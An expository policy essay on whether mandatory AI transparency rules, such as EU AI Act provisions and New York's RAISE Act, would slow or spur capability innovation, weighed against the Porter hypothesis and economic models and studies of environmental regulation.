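# Would Mandatory Transparency Slow or Spur AI Capability Innovation?

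## What an AI transparency rule can require and what the Porter hypothesis predicts

A transparency mandate for artificial intelligence (AI) is a legal duty to make an AI system, or facts about it, visible to regulators, users or the public. The European Union and several American states have enacted such mandates, most of which concern documents. A stricter mandate could require developers to build their systems so that a qualified inspector can follow how they work. Developers would have to spend money, staff time and computing power to comply, and their systems might lose some capability, meaning how well they perform tasks.

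Economists disagree about what happens once firms have paid a cost of this kind. The rule may act as a pure tax, using up resources and slowing progress without prompting any innovation that repays part of the cost. Or the pressure to comply may lead firms to discoveries that repay some of the cost, or even more than all of it. Michael Porter of Harvard Business School argued for the second possibility in a 1991 essay about pollution. Whether his argument applies to AI depends first on what a rule requires developers to do.

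### Why large neural networks are hard to inspect

In a conventional computer program, a person wrote every rule. If a bank's program refuses loans to anyone whose debts exceed half their income, an inspector can find the line that does it. A neural network, the technology behind today's large AI models, has no such line. It consists of layers of units that do simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes a new number to the next layer. Developers choose the training data and the architecture (how many layers there are, and how they connect), but a training program sets the weights. It repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. Large models have billions of weights, and the largest have far more.

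An inspector with a complete copy of the model can therefore read every number in it and still not know why it refused the loan. The weights have no labels. Units often respond to several unrelated things, and one idea is often spread across many of them. Asking the model for its reasons does not settle the question, because the same network produces the answer, which may not match the calculation behind the original decision.

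Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model that has already been trained. An inspectable architecture avoids some of that work by constraining the design beforehand. The simplest example is a credit scorecard, which awards points for income, debts and so on, and which a clerk can recompute by hand. Nobody knows how to build a modern language model as a scorecard, and it remains unclear how inspectable a more ambitious design can be without losing too much capability.

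The EU officially gives opacity as one of its reasons for regulating AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page explains that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to assess whether a job applicant or benefit claimant has been unfairly disadvantaged. *Recital 72*, one of the law's introductory paragraphs explaining its reasons, also refers to the "opacity and complexity" of certain systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

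### Four kinds of mandate

Mandates differ in how much they affect the way developers build AI systems. The least intrusive require a developer to publish documents, or give them to a regulator, that describe how it trained and tested the model, what risks it found, and what went wrong after release. A developer can write such documents about any model without changing it.

Other mandates give people a right to an explanation of a decision that affects them. A lender, for example, must then give reasons for each loan it refuses. It can get those reasons from a separate tool that approximates the finished model's behaviour, so the model itself may stay as opaque as before.

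Access mandates let inspectors run their own tests on a system, read its source code or examine its weights. The developer pays for secure facilities and for staff to answer questions. How much inspectors learn from the weights depends on the state of interpretability research, since the weights are unlabelled numbers even to the developer.

An architecture mandate applies before training begins and allows developers to build only models whose internal workings a qualified person can follow. If such models perform worse, or need more computing power to perform as well, the rule directly reduces capability. Regulators could write the mandate in two ways, and the choice matters a good deal to Porter's argument. A design standard would name the technology that every model of a certain size must use. A performance standard would set a required result, such as an independent expert being able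 to trace a decision to its causes with a stated accuracy, and would leave the method to the developer.

### What current law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the first three kinds. For general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build products, *Article 53* requires developers to document training, testing and evaluation results and give this documentation to regulators on request. Developers must also inform the companies that build on their models and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists further duties for developers of the most advanced models, including risk assessment and incident reporting. Article 53 mentions architecture only as information to disclose. Developers that release a model under an open licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture are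 exempt from some of the documentation requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Article 50 covers what users see. According to the European Commission's summary, providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. PYMNTS's *EU, California Converge on AI Transparency Rules, Shifting Focus to Enterprise Governance* (2026) points to a similar California law on detecting AI content and describes both laws as a move from telling users about AI to building technical controls. But these controls apply to the model's output and don't affect whether anyone can understand how the model works.

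*Article 86*, in the European Commission's text, gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and to which a listed high-risk system contributed. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank could probably do this without understanding the underlying network at all.

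The Act goes much further on access. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and request access for that purpose, including to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, specifies that this can include access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. Access may extend to every level that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would track what the evaluators do.

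The provision closest to an architecture mandate is the European Commission's *Article 13*, which covers high-risk systems such as software that sorts job applications. Providers must design these systems so that their operation is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This affects design, but only through a loose performance standard. The instructions for use must describe the system's technical capacity to explain its output only "where applicable", which suggests that a system without that capacity could still comply.

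Article 13 does not yet apply because the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management (European Parliament, *AI Act* timeline). Developers therefore still have no agreed engineering definition of "sufficiently transparent".

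In the United States, the states have acted first. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, the most powerful ones, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes their common ground as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). All developers of these models must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so rivals will not see them. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts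 the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The table is current as of early December 2026. The EU dates come from ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* and the European Parliament's timeline, and the American dates come from Bot Mutiny and Chip Dispatch.

| Law | Kind of mandate | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Documents | Applies since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
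| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Notices and content marks | Applies since 2 August 2026; since 2 December 2026 for certain content-generating systems already on the market |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of decisions | General start date of 2 August 2026, but the high-risk classification rules behind it start on 2 December 2027, so probably little practical effect before then |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Access | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
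| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Design for interpretable output | Starts on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| California SB 53 | Documents and incident reports | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Documents and incident reports | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Documents and incident reports | Starts in 2027 |

A proposed second version of New York's RAISE Act would give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop models and would require independent audits, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Congress has not enacted a counterpart to the state laws, and bills on frontier AI were still pending in early December 2026. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the group Americans for Responsible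 Innovation has proposed another document rule, under which firms would disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

None of the duties described here requires a particular architecture, inspectable or otherwise, and a developer can meet all those now in force with an ordinary opaque network. Firms' behavior under these laws is therefore evidence about the cost of producing documents and granting access, but only indirect evidence about a rule on how to build the model. Arguments about such a rule have to rely on evidence from other industries.

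### Porter's claim

Before Porter, most economists reasoned that environmental rules must reduce profits, because a rule narrows a firm's options and a firm that could profit from polluting less would already be doing so. In a 1991 essay, Porter argued that strict rules do not inevitably hurt a firm's competitive advantage over rivals and that "indeed, they often enhance it" (quoted in Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011, *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*). *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (Porter and van der Linde, 1995) made the full argument that properly designed standards can trigger innovation that partly or more than fully offsets the cost of complying. The paper called these gains innovation offsets.

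Their central premise is that pollution is waste. A factory that discharges a chemical has paid for something it didn't use, so the search for a cleaner process may turn up a cheaper one. The Robbins Company, a jewellery maker in Massachusetts, faced closure for violating its discharge permits. It installed a closed system that purified and reused its plating water. The system cost $220,000, against about $500,000 for a conventional treatment plant, and saved over $115,000 a year. The purified water was also 40 times cleaner than city water, which improved the plating and reduced rejects. Scientists at the electronics company Raytheon first thought they could not do without the ozone-depleting solvents they used to clean circuit boards. After governments banned the solvents, the scientists found a replacement that lowered operating costs and raised average product quality.

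Why would a firm need a law to find such savings? Porter and van der Linde gave five reasons:

1. Regulation signals where a firm is probably wasting resources and where better technology might lie.
2. Rules that require firms to gather information raise awareness inside the firm. The American Toxics Release Inventory required more than 20,000 plants to report their releases of some 320 chemicals, and in the authors' account such reporting often led to improvements without any order to cut pollution.
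3. A rule makes it more certain that investment in the area will pay.
4. Outside pressure overcomes inertia and prompts new thinking.
5. During the transition, a common rule stops any one firm from gaining ground by avoiding the investment.

All five reasons assume that firms overlook profitable opportunities, and many economists reject that assumption for profit-maximising firms. The second reason would apply even to an AI mandate that required only documents.

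The authors also conceded that the gains sometimes fall short of what a firm spends on complying, especially in the early years, before firms have learned to make the new solutions cheaply. They acknowledged that even a long list of cases does not prove that firms can always innovate in this way. The cases are mostly successes that someone chose to write up. One was a dye plant in New Jersey whose process changes raised yield by 40 percent, but which later closed.

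In this account, the outcome depends heavily on how strict the rule is and how much freedom it leaves firms. Firms can meet a lax rule with "end-of-pipe" measures, which treat the waste without changing the process. A strict rule forces them to redesign the process, and Porter and van der Linde thought that the offsets might then rise faster than the costs. An explanation tool attached to a finished network looks much like an end-of-pipe measure, while an inspectable architecture looks like a redesign. On this reasoning, the most demanding AI mandate would also be the most likely to recover its cost.

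But the same authors wanted rules to specify "outcomes, not technologies". They warned that legislating as if one technology were always best "almost guarantees that innovation will not occur", though they allowed an exception, as a last resort, for extreme hazards that need immediate action. They also wanted as little uncertainty as possible at every stage of the regulatory process. A strict performance standard would come closer to meeting these criteria than a law that named one approved architecture, which would fail them. Article 13 of the AI Act leaves the method open, as they advised, but its vague threshold, missing standards and postponed start provide little of the certainty they wanted.

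Later economists split the hypothesis into three versions, which Ambec and colleagues set out. The weak version is that well-designed rules prompt some innovation, which may or may not benefit the firm. The narrow version is that flexible rules prompt more innovation than prescriptive ones. The strong version is that the innovation often more than repays the cost of the rule. The weak version can be true of a rule that leaves firms considerably poorer, so evidence for it does little to support the strong one. There is also a middle case, in which the innovation recovers only part of the rule's cost.

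### Which outcome, and over what period

None of the three versions is about capability, so evidence for one of them does not show whether capability rose. Suppose that a developer with 100 researchers responds to an architecture mandate by moving 20 of them from general performance to inspectable design and hiring five more to help. Total research rises, and so do profits, because hospitals that distrusted the old model start to buy the new one. The next model may still be worse at its tasks than it would have been, because 20 fewer people worked on performance. A study of research spending would then support the weak version, and a study of profits the strong one, despite the loss of capability. Capability can also rise without raising the developer's profits. Researchers who can see inside a model might find a flaw and improve performance by fixing it. If rivals copy the fix, capability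 rises across the industry, but the firm that paid for the work earns nothing extra.

The usual measures of innovation do not remove the ambiguity. Ambec and colleagues note that researchers generally measure innovation by research spending or patents, whereas Porter and van der Linde also included how a firm markets and supports its products. Porter was most interested in competitiveness, which depends on position relative to rivals. A country's firms can become more competitive without the industry as a whole advancing any faster.

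Critics raised a version of this problem with Porter and van der Linde, arguing that innovation to satisfy regulators might crowd out more productive work. They replied that environmental spending was a small share of investment in all but a few industries (3.3 percent of capital investment in paints and coatings in 1989), and that firms had explored the area too little to have run out of good ideas. Their first point is weaker for AI, because an architecture mandate would affect the whole of every training run it covered.

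Time raises a separate difficulty. A rule can set developers back once, after which they advance at the old pace, or it can lower the pace itself. The compute penalty, the number of times more computing power an inspectable model needs to match an ordinary one, makes the difference easy to calculate. Suppose that the effective computing power available for training multiplies by G each year, and that the penalty is a constant k. A developer under the mandate then trails an unregulated one by

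ln k / ln G years.

If G is 4 and k is 4, the lag is one year and stays at one year. Now suppose a rule imposes no initial penalty but diverts enough effort to reduce yearly growth from a factor of 4 to a factor of 3. After t years the lag is t × (1 − ln 3 / ln 4), or about 0.21t, which is two and a half months after one year, about a year after five years, and more than four years after twenty. (These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.) An evaluation three years after the law took effect would find a lag of twelve months from the one-off penalty and seven and a half months from the slower growth. It would therefore rank the one-off penalty as more harmful, even though slower growth causes the longer lag in the long run.

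The compute penalty can change over time. If it grows as models get larger, it causes a lasting slowdown instead of a single delay. If developers learn to build inspectable models with less extra compute, the lag shrinks, and Porter and van der Linde's remark about the short term implies that it will. Applied to capability instead of profit, the strong version of the hypothesis would require a penalty below 1, meaning that the inspectable design had become the more efficient one.

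## Economic theory: when a costly rule can raise innovation

In *Tightening Environmental Standards* (1995), Palmer, Oates and Portney defended the older view, against Porter and van der Linde, that a firm already maximising profit cannot gain from a rule that only removes options. They regarded innovation offsets as special cases, and as "minuscule" compared with the cost of pollution control.

The critics' main figures came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Economic Analysis. *Do Green Regulations Pay?* in The Wilson Quarterly reports that the United States spent $102 billion on pollution abatement and control in 1992 and recovered less than $2 billion of it through offsets. The critics also quoted officials at Dow Chemical and three other firms from Porter and van der Linde's own list of successes, who all said that environmental protection remained a significant net cost to their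 company. They argued that with hundreds of thousands of firms under regulation, it would be hard not to find some that had gained.

This is strong evidence that offsets do not usually cover the whole cost. It is weaker evidence against Porter and van der Linde's claim, which was only about well-designed rules, because the national total also includes badly designed ones. An estimate of cost savings may also miss improvements in the product.

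Porter and van der Linde answered the theoretical point by arguing that firms have not already found every profitable opportunity, because they have limited attention and many possible improvements to look into. Their example was Green Lights, a voluntary programme in which the Environmental Protection Agency advised firms on saving electricity. Of the lighting projects that firms reported, nearly 80 percent paid for themselves within two years, yet the firms had not carried them out before joining. This suggests that firms overlook easy savings. But Green Lights offered advice to volunteers, so it is at least as much evidence for free advice as for a mandate.

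Researchers at Resources for the Future replied that overlooking a saving is not necessarily a mistake. Searching for improvements is costly, so a sensible firm stops when it expects further searching to cost more than it would gain. Some savings will remain undiscovered, and a rule that forces firms to search more will occasionally uncover one. A fair assessment of the rule would also count the searches that found nothing. If firms lack the information to identify good investments, regulators probably lack it too.

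Simulations that the economist David Popp published in 2005 help reconcile the success stories with the national figures. The returns to research are highly skewed, so a few projects save a great deal of money even when the average project does not repay the cost of the rule. Kriechel and Ziesemer (2009) report in *The environmental Porter hypothesis* that innovation in these simulations often repaid the whole cost, though not in most cases. Even a long list of successes therefore does not show how the typical firm fares.

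A rule can leave firms better off on average only if something was going wrong before it took effect. Economists have modelled several such failures, some within firms and others between them.

### Managers who pass up good investments

One possibility is that managers put off work that they know is worthwhile. Suppose that a manager can spend c now to gain V in the next period. In the standard account the manager invests whenever c < δV, where δ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Ambec and Barla (2006), in *Can Environmental Regulations be Good for Business?*, describe a manager who uses δ to compare any two future dates but multiplies it by a further factor β, also below 1, when one of the dates is today. This manager plans to make every investment for which c < δV, but when the day comes makes only those for which

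c < βδV.

Any project that costs more than βδV but less than δV stays on next year's list indefinitely.

Some illustrative numbers show what a rule could do about this. Let V be 100, δ 0.95 and β 0.7. The manager should accept any project costing less than 95 but in fact accepts only those costing less than 66.5. A project that costs 80 would be worth 15 to the firm, and it never happens. Now suppose that a regulator imposes an immediate fine of 20 on firms that don't invest. The manager's limit rises to 86.5, the project goes ahead and the firm gains 15. A fine of 40 would raise the limit to 106.5, and the manager would then also accept projects that cost between 95 and 106.5, which lose money. (The smaller fine can do harm too. If the project costs 90, the manager pays the fine and still doesn't invest.)

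The regulator in this example doesn't need to understand the technology better than the manager does, which partly answers the objection about information, but it does need to target the right range of projects. Firms can also address the problem themselves. A manager who recognises the habit can make a commitment that is awkward to break. Ambec and Barla's example is certification under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that commits a firm to continuous improvement. Firms that keep postponing good investments should also lose out to competitors. The researchers at Resources for the Future expected such waste to survive mainly where competition is weak and where large, complex organisations make it hard for outsiders to see. Regulators are also outsiders, so they may have trouble seeing the waste in those organisations.

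Cautious managers can cause a similar shortfall. If they give more weight to bad outcomes than to good ones, they will do less research than would maximize the firm's average profit. In a 1994 model by Peter Kennedy, which Ambec and Barla review, a rule corrects this only if it raises the payoff from successful research by more than it raises the payoff from unsuccessful research. It is hard to say how often that condition holds.

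Managers may also mislead the people they work for. *A Theoretical Foundation of the Porter Hypothesis* (Ambec and Barla, 2001) showed that a rule can raise both innovation and profit by making it cheaper for a firm to get honest reports from its own managers. In the paper's model, the manager conceals whether a research project has produced a cleaner and more productive technology, and the owner has to pay a bonus to hear about a success. Later summaries often describe the manager instead as exaggerating the cost of new technology.

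Suppose the firm earns 150 with the new technology and 100 with the old one, and the bonus is 20. The owner could try to reduce the bonus by threatening to cut production whenever the manager reports failure, since the manager's pay depends on output. Suppose this threat would lower the bonus to 10, and carrying it out would cost the firm 30. If research succeeds 80 percent of the time, the threat saves 8 on average and costs 6, so the owner would like to make it. But the manager won't believe it, because once the manager has reported failure, a production cut hurts both of them and they will agree to drop it.

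A limit on emissions can solve this problem because it forces the firm to produce less with the old, dirtier technology, whether the owner wants to or not. The firm's expected profit rises from 124 to 126. Its incentive to do research grows much more, because success now earns it 70 more than failure, up from 30. But if research succeeds only half the time, the same rule saves the firm 5 on average and costs it 15 on average, so its expected profit falls by 10.

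This mechanism works by making the old technology less attractive, and the firm gains from having less freedom. That fits poorly with the narrow version of the hypothesis, in which flexible rules do best. Ambec and Barla note in their 2006 survey that flexible regulation is not obviously the best way to overcome inertia inside organisations.

### Research that benefits rivals

Even a firm with perfect managers may do too little research if its rivals can use the results. Economists call the rivals' benefit a spillover. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each spend 10 on research that both can use, and each project returns 6 to each firm. The table shows the profit or loss from every combination of choices.

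| | B invests | B does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests** | A +2, B +2 | A −4, B +6 |
| **A does not invest** | A +6, B −4 | A 0, B 0 |

If B invests, A earns 2 by investing and 6 by not investing. If B does not invest, A loses 4 by investing and earns nothing by not investing. A therefore does better by not investing, whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Neither invests and both earn nothing, although both could have earned 2. A mandate that requires both to do the research makes each better off, even though neither firm has made a mistake. Palmer and colleagues' objection concerns a profit-maximising firm that chooses alone. Here, each firm's profit depends on what the other does, and the rule changes both choices at once.

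The result is sensitive to the size of the return. If each project returns 4 to each firm instead of 6, a firm that invests alone loses 6. When both invest, each receives 8 for its 10 and loses 2. The mandate then recovers 80 percent of its cost and is still a net cost to the firms. It has raised research spending from nothing to 20 in both cases, so a study of research budgets could not tell them apart. In general, with n firms, a cost of c and a return of r to each firm from each project, a mandate makes every firm better off when

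c/n < r < c.

If the return is below this range, the research loses money even when every firm does it, and if the return is above it, each firm would invest without a mandate. The range widens as the number of firms grows. With three firms, for example, a return of 4 gives each firm 12 for the 10 it spends.

This assumes that the projects add to one another. If the rule led both developers to make the same discovery separately, the second project would add nothing. Each firm would then pay 10 for a return of 6, so the mandate would leave it 4 worse off rather than better off. Requiring every developer to solve the same problem in the same way could easily cause this duplication.

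Mohr (2002), in *Technical Change, External Economies, and the Porter Hypothesis*, modelled a new technology that becomes more productive as the whole industry gains experience with it. The first firm to switch goes through an unproductive early period and later firms benefit from its experience, so every firm waits for another to go first. A rule that makes all of them switch can leave the industry better off in the long run, though output suffers at first. Osang and Nandy (2003), in *Environmental Regulation of Polluting Firms*, found a similar problem, in which two competing firms both keep an old technology although both would earn more with the new one. This happens only for some values of the costs and other parameters in their model.

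In some other models, self-interest and mutual benefit conflict less. In *The R&D investment decision game with product differentiation*, Buccella, Fanti and Gori took a standard model of research with spillovers and let the two firms sell products that are not perfect substitutes. The conflict disappeared because each firm now wanted to do the research anyway. So spillovers alone don't prove that firms need a mandate.

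Governments can also pay for such research directly. Researchers at Resources for the Future accepted that spillovers may justify a subsidy, but doubted that they justify policies meant to give one country's firms an advantage, since the results rarely stay in one country. This doubt matters less for capability across an industry, because knowledge that spreads abroad still improves models there. Another advantage of a subsidy is that it need not restrict what firms build.

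### Standards that change how firms compete

A mandate can also help firms by changing which products they offer. *Strategic quality competition and the Porter Hypothesis* (André, González and Porteiro, 2009) models two firms that each choose between a standard product and a greener, higher-quality one, and then compete on price. Both firms may choose the standard product even though each would earn more if both sold the green one.

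Suppose, for illustration, that each firm earns 8 when both sell the standard product and 10 when both sell the green one. If they choose differently, the green firm earns 5 and its cheaper rival earns 12. Each firm then prefers the standard product whatever the other does. A fine of 4 on the standard product reverses this. A firm facing a green rival now earns 8 from the standard product and 10 from the green one, while a firm facing a standard rival earns 4 from the standard product and 5 from the green one. Both firms therefore sell the green product, earn 2 more than before, and pay no fine. Consumers may gain as well, and André and colleagues found that they always do when the green product is also more cost-efficient to make.

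This works without knowledge leaking between firms, but only if customers value the better product and firms compete on price. *Vertical Differentiation in a Cournot Industry* (Lambertini and Tampieri, 2011) keeps most of the model but has the firms choose how much to produce instead of what price to charge. This kind of competition is less intense and suits industries in which capacity is hard to expand, such as car manufacturing. Both firms then choose the green product without any rule, even if it costs more to develop, as long as the extra cost is smaller than the extra profit.

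When firms have different costs, a standard's effect depends on how strict it is. In Farzin and Akao's *Environmental Quality in a Differentiated Duopoly* (2007), a low standard changes nothing because both firms already exceed it. An intermediate standard can reduce the low-cost firm's profit and increase its high-cost rival's. It can also lower average quality below what the firms would have chosen themselves. Gori and Sodini (2024), in *Green quality choice in a duopoly*, also found that outcomes vary with the parameters. At one extreme, neither firm has any reason to adopt the cleaner technology, and at the other, both adopt it willingly. The firms' self-interest doesn't conflict with their mutual benefit at either extreme.

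In another group of models, strict regulation can help a country's firms at the expense of foreign ones. It commits domestic firms to research that lowers their production costs. Foreign rivals expect them to expand, so they produce less and do less research themselves. Resources for the Future's researchers considered this possible but unlikely. The cleaner process must also be cheaper, and the later savings must outweigh the early cost of the rule. The argument also fails if firms compete on price. André and colleagues' argument depends on price competition, at least in the form that Lambertini and Tampieri tested, so an advocate of regulation could not easily use both arguments for the same industry. Since part of the domestic gain comes from foreign firms doing less research, higher profits at home don't imply that the technology advances faster overall.

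Timing can matter in the same way. Kriechel and Ziesemer modelled two firms deciding when to adopt a technology that becomes cheaper over time. The first adopter earns more for a while, so both may race to be first and waste much of the gain by adopting too early. A small tax on the home firm until it adopts guarantees that it will adopt first, which ends the race and raises its profit. If the order of adoption was already settled, the same tax reduces its profit. A higher tax brings adoption forward in every case, so a regulator who saw firms adopting sooner could not infer that the rule had raised their profits.

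The same authors examined many of the case studies behind the Porter hypothesis and found that many involved an explicit or implicit subsidy for cleaner behaviour. If the policy made the investment profitable, the firm had not been overlooking a profitable investment beforehand. The case would show that firms respond to incentives, which Palmer and colleagues never disputed.

Ambec and Barla concluded from the theoretical literature that, if firms do maximise profit, a Porter effect needs a second distortion besides pollution, such as hidden information, market power or spillovers. The rule must also change that distortion in a way that raises the firms' profit. This can mean making the distortion worse, as in one of their examples, where a rule increases firms' market power. Brännlund and Lundgren (2009), in *Environmental policy without costs?*, called the necessary circumstances "rather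 non-general". These models therefore show that the hypothesis is possible, but not that it is likely. An advocate of a transparency mandate can still use them to look for a particular failure among AI developers that the mandate would correct.

### When a rule moves research instead of adding to it

Most of these models are about whether firms do more research or adopt technology sooner. A rule also affects which technologies they work on. The idea that economic conditions steer invention goes back at least to John Hicks in 1932, and economists now call the process directed technical change. Porter and van der Linde accepted this idea, writing that firms can't innovate in every direction at once, so regulation can influence the direction of innovation "either for better or for worse".

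A rule that favours one technology makes research on it more valuable, because more firms will have to use the results. It also shrinks the market for the alternative, which reduces the reward for improving it. Joshua Gans worked out an example in 2010, which Ambec and colleagues cite as a counterargument to the Porter hypothesis. A tighter cap on emissions reduces how much fossil fuel firms burn, which weakens their incentive to find ways to burn it more efficiently. Similarly, a law that banned opaque AI models above a certain size would give developers less reason to improve large opaque models.

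A rule can draw money and staff away from other research even if the rewards for that research stay the same. Ambec and colleagues report a 1998 study by Wayne Gray and Ronald Shadbegian in which stricter air and water rules tended to divert American paper mills' investment from productivity to pollution control. Economists call this crowding out, and it is most likely when the resource is hard to expand. If only a limited number of people can design large AI models, a developer that hires more of them for compliance will probably take them from other developers, and the industry will gain few or none.

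This makes patents easy to misread. Imagine an industry that files 1,000 patents a year, 50 of them on technology for complying with a rule. The government tightens the rule, and a few years later the industry files 150 compliance patents and 850 others. Compliance patents have tripled, but total patenting has not changed and other patents have fallen by about a tenth. A researcher who counted only the compliance patents would conclude that the rule had greatly increased innovation. Real studies show a similar contrast. Several of those that Ambec and colleagues review found that regulation goes with more environmental patents, but the one they cite on patents of all kinds found no statistically significant link.

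Patents can also overstate innovation, because a firm may hold a patent without using it. Kriechel and Ziesemer summarise a model by the economist Hübner in which stricter environmental policy can make such "sleeping" patents more or less likely. Ambec and Barla point out that the new research may take place at specialist suppliers of pollution-control equipment, so a study that covers only the regulated firms may find no effect when there is one. In AI, the equivalent supplier would be a company that sells inspection tools to developers.

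Average performance is no safer a guide. In a model by Anastasios Xepapadeas and Aart de Zeeuw, a tax on emissions leads firms to scrap their oldest machines, which raises the average productivity of those that remain. Profits fall all the same. Nobody has invented a better machine, either. By the same logic, an AI rule that drove weak models off the market would raise average capability without advancing the best models. (A later model by Gustav Feichtinger and colleagues allows the opposite, with the tax making the average machine older.)

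A simple calculation shows how useful compliance research would have to be for capability to rise. Suppose that a developer moves x researchers from general performance to inspectable design and hires h more for the same work. Let s be the contribution that one researcher on inspectable design makes to general performance, as a fraction of what a researcher working directly on performance contributes. The developer loses x units of performance research and gains s(x + h), so capability rises only if

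s > x / (x + h).

If the developer moves 20 people and hires five, s must exceed 0.8. If it hires nobody, s must exceed 1, so research on making models inspectable would have to improve performance more than research on performance itself does. This condition is demanding, but it probably overstates the difficulty somewhat, because a sensible developer would move the people whose work on performance mattered least. If those 20 had been half as productive as the average researcher, s would have to exceed only 0.4 with the five new hires, or 0.5 without them.

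Over a longer period, s may change. Early results can make later ones easier, so a technology that few people had worked on may improve quickly once a rule directs research towards it. The compute penalty of an inspectable architecture could fall in this way. This is perhaps the most hopeful route from directed technical change to higher capability, but it depends on why developers had neglected the technology. A mandate could start the process if nobody had wanted to pay for the early learning, as in Mohr's model. But if the technology was inherently less efficient, it would absorb the extra research and remain behind.

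## Statistical studies of environmental regulation

In theory, a costly rule can leave firms better or worse off, so economists have used data to learn which happens more often. Pollution rules suit this purpose because governments have applied them to thousands of factories since the early 1970s. But the strictest rules fall on heavily polluting industries, which also differ from other industries in how much research they do and how fast they grow. Simply comparing strictly and lightly regulated firms therefore confuses the effect of the rules with the effect of being in a heavily polluting industry.

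### Research spending and patents

Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, faced this problem in an early test of the weak version. They combined a Census survey of American manufacturers' spending on pollution control with data on the research and development (R&D) that 24 industries paid for between 1975 and 1991. Industries that spent more on compliance did less research, because high-technology industries do a lot of research and spend relatively little on pollution control. But when Jaffe and Palmer compared each industry with itself over time, a 1 percent rise in compliance spending went with about 0.15 percent more R&D the following year. At that rate, an industry that doubled its compliance spending would do about 11 percent more research.

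The results behind this average vary widely by industry. A third of the industries showed a clear positive link whether compliance spending was measured for the previous year or as a five-year average, while makers of fabricated metal products did clearly less research as their compliance spending rose. The link may also have other explanations. For example, an industry that is doing well may build new factories, with the pollution equipment they need, and expand its laboratories at the same time. Jaffe and Palmer controlled for industry size, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

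The extra research did not lead to a detectable rise in patents; the estimated effect was slightly negative but not statistically distinguishable from zero. Jaffe and Palmer also found no significant effect when they looked only at industries where new processes made up more than 40 percent of patents. Poor data may be part of the reason. The patent office classifies inventions by technology, so a fuel-injection controller from General Motors would probably count as an electronics patent rather than a car-industry one. But the research may also have produced little. Jaffe and Palmer could not say whether it was "an expensive diversion" from other work or a sign that firms had started to think in new ways. They added that it might have crowded out research in other industries.

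Studies that count only environmental patents find a clearer response. Ambec and colleagues describe work by David Popp on strict limits for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides in the United States, Germany and Japan. Patents on the relevant control technology rose sharply in each country after it introduced the limits. Counting only these patents cannot show whether firms gave up other inventions to make them.

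*Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) looked for that trade-off in the EU's carbon market, where operators need permits for the carbon dioxide they emit. The market covers individual installations above certain sizes, so one firm may be regulated while a similar firm is not. The study matched regulated firms with similar unregulated ones and used a form of difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much each group changed over the same period, to study their patenting. If low-carbon patents rose by 30 percent among regulated firms and by 20 percent among their matches, for instance, the method would attribute only the 10-point difference to the market.

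"Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change" found that the European Union's carbon market had raised low-carbon innovation among regulated firms by as much as 10 percent, without reducing their patents on other technologies. The market had no effect on innovation at other companies. This is better evidence for the weak version of the Porter hypothesis, that regulation spurs some kinds of innovation, than Jaffe and Palmer's study, because a general boom in clean technology would also have raised innovation in the comparison group.

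The finding on other technologies needs more caution. According to Calel and Dechezleprêtre's slides, the firms in their sample filed over 25,000 patents, of which 2 percent protected low-carbon technology. A 10 percent increase in low-carbon patents would therefore add about 0.2 percent to all patents. If the firms had dropped an equal number of other inventions, their other patents would have fallen by about 0.2 percent, and few studies could detect a change that small. The market shifted only a small part of these firms' research, so the result is a poor guide to the effects of a rule that shifts a large part.

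### Profits and productivity

Tests of the strong version need data on firms' performance as well as their inventions. *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance* (Lanoie, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues, 2011) used both for about 4,200 manufacturing plants in seven countries. The data came from a 2003 postal survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Managers reported how strict they found environmental policy, whether their plant had a budget for environmental R&D, and how its revenue had compared with its costs over three years.

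The researchers first estimated how strictness affected the chance that a plant had a research budget. They then used the predicted rather than actual budgets to explain business performance, because a well-run plant might do research and earn good profits without one causing the other. Plants under stricter policy were more likely to have a budget, and the predicted budgets were associated with better performance. But strictness also directly reduced performance, and Ambec and colleagues report that the gain from innovation offset only part of this loss.

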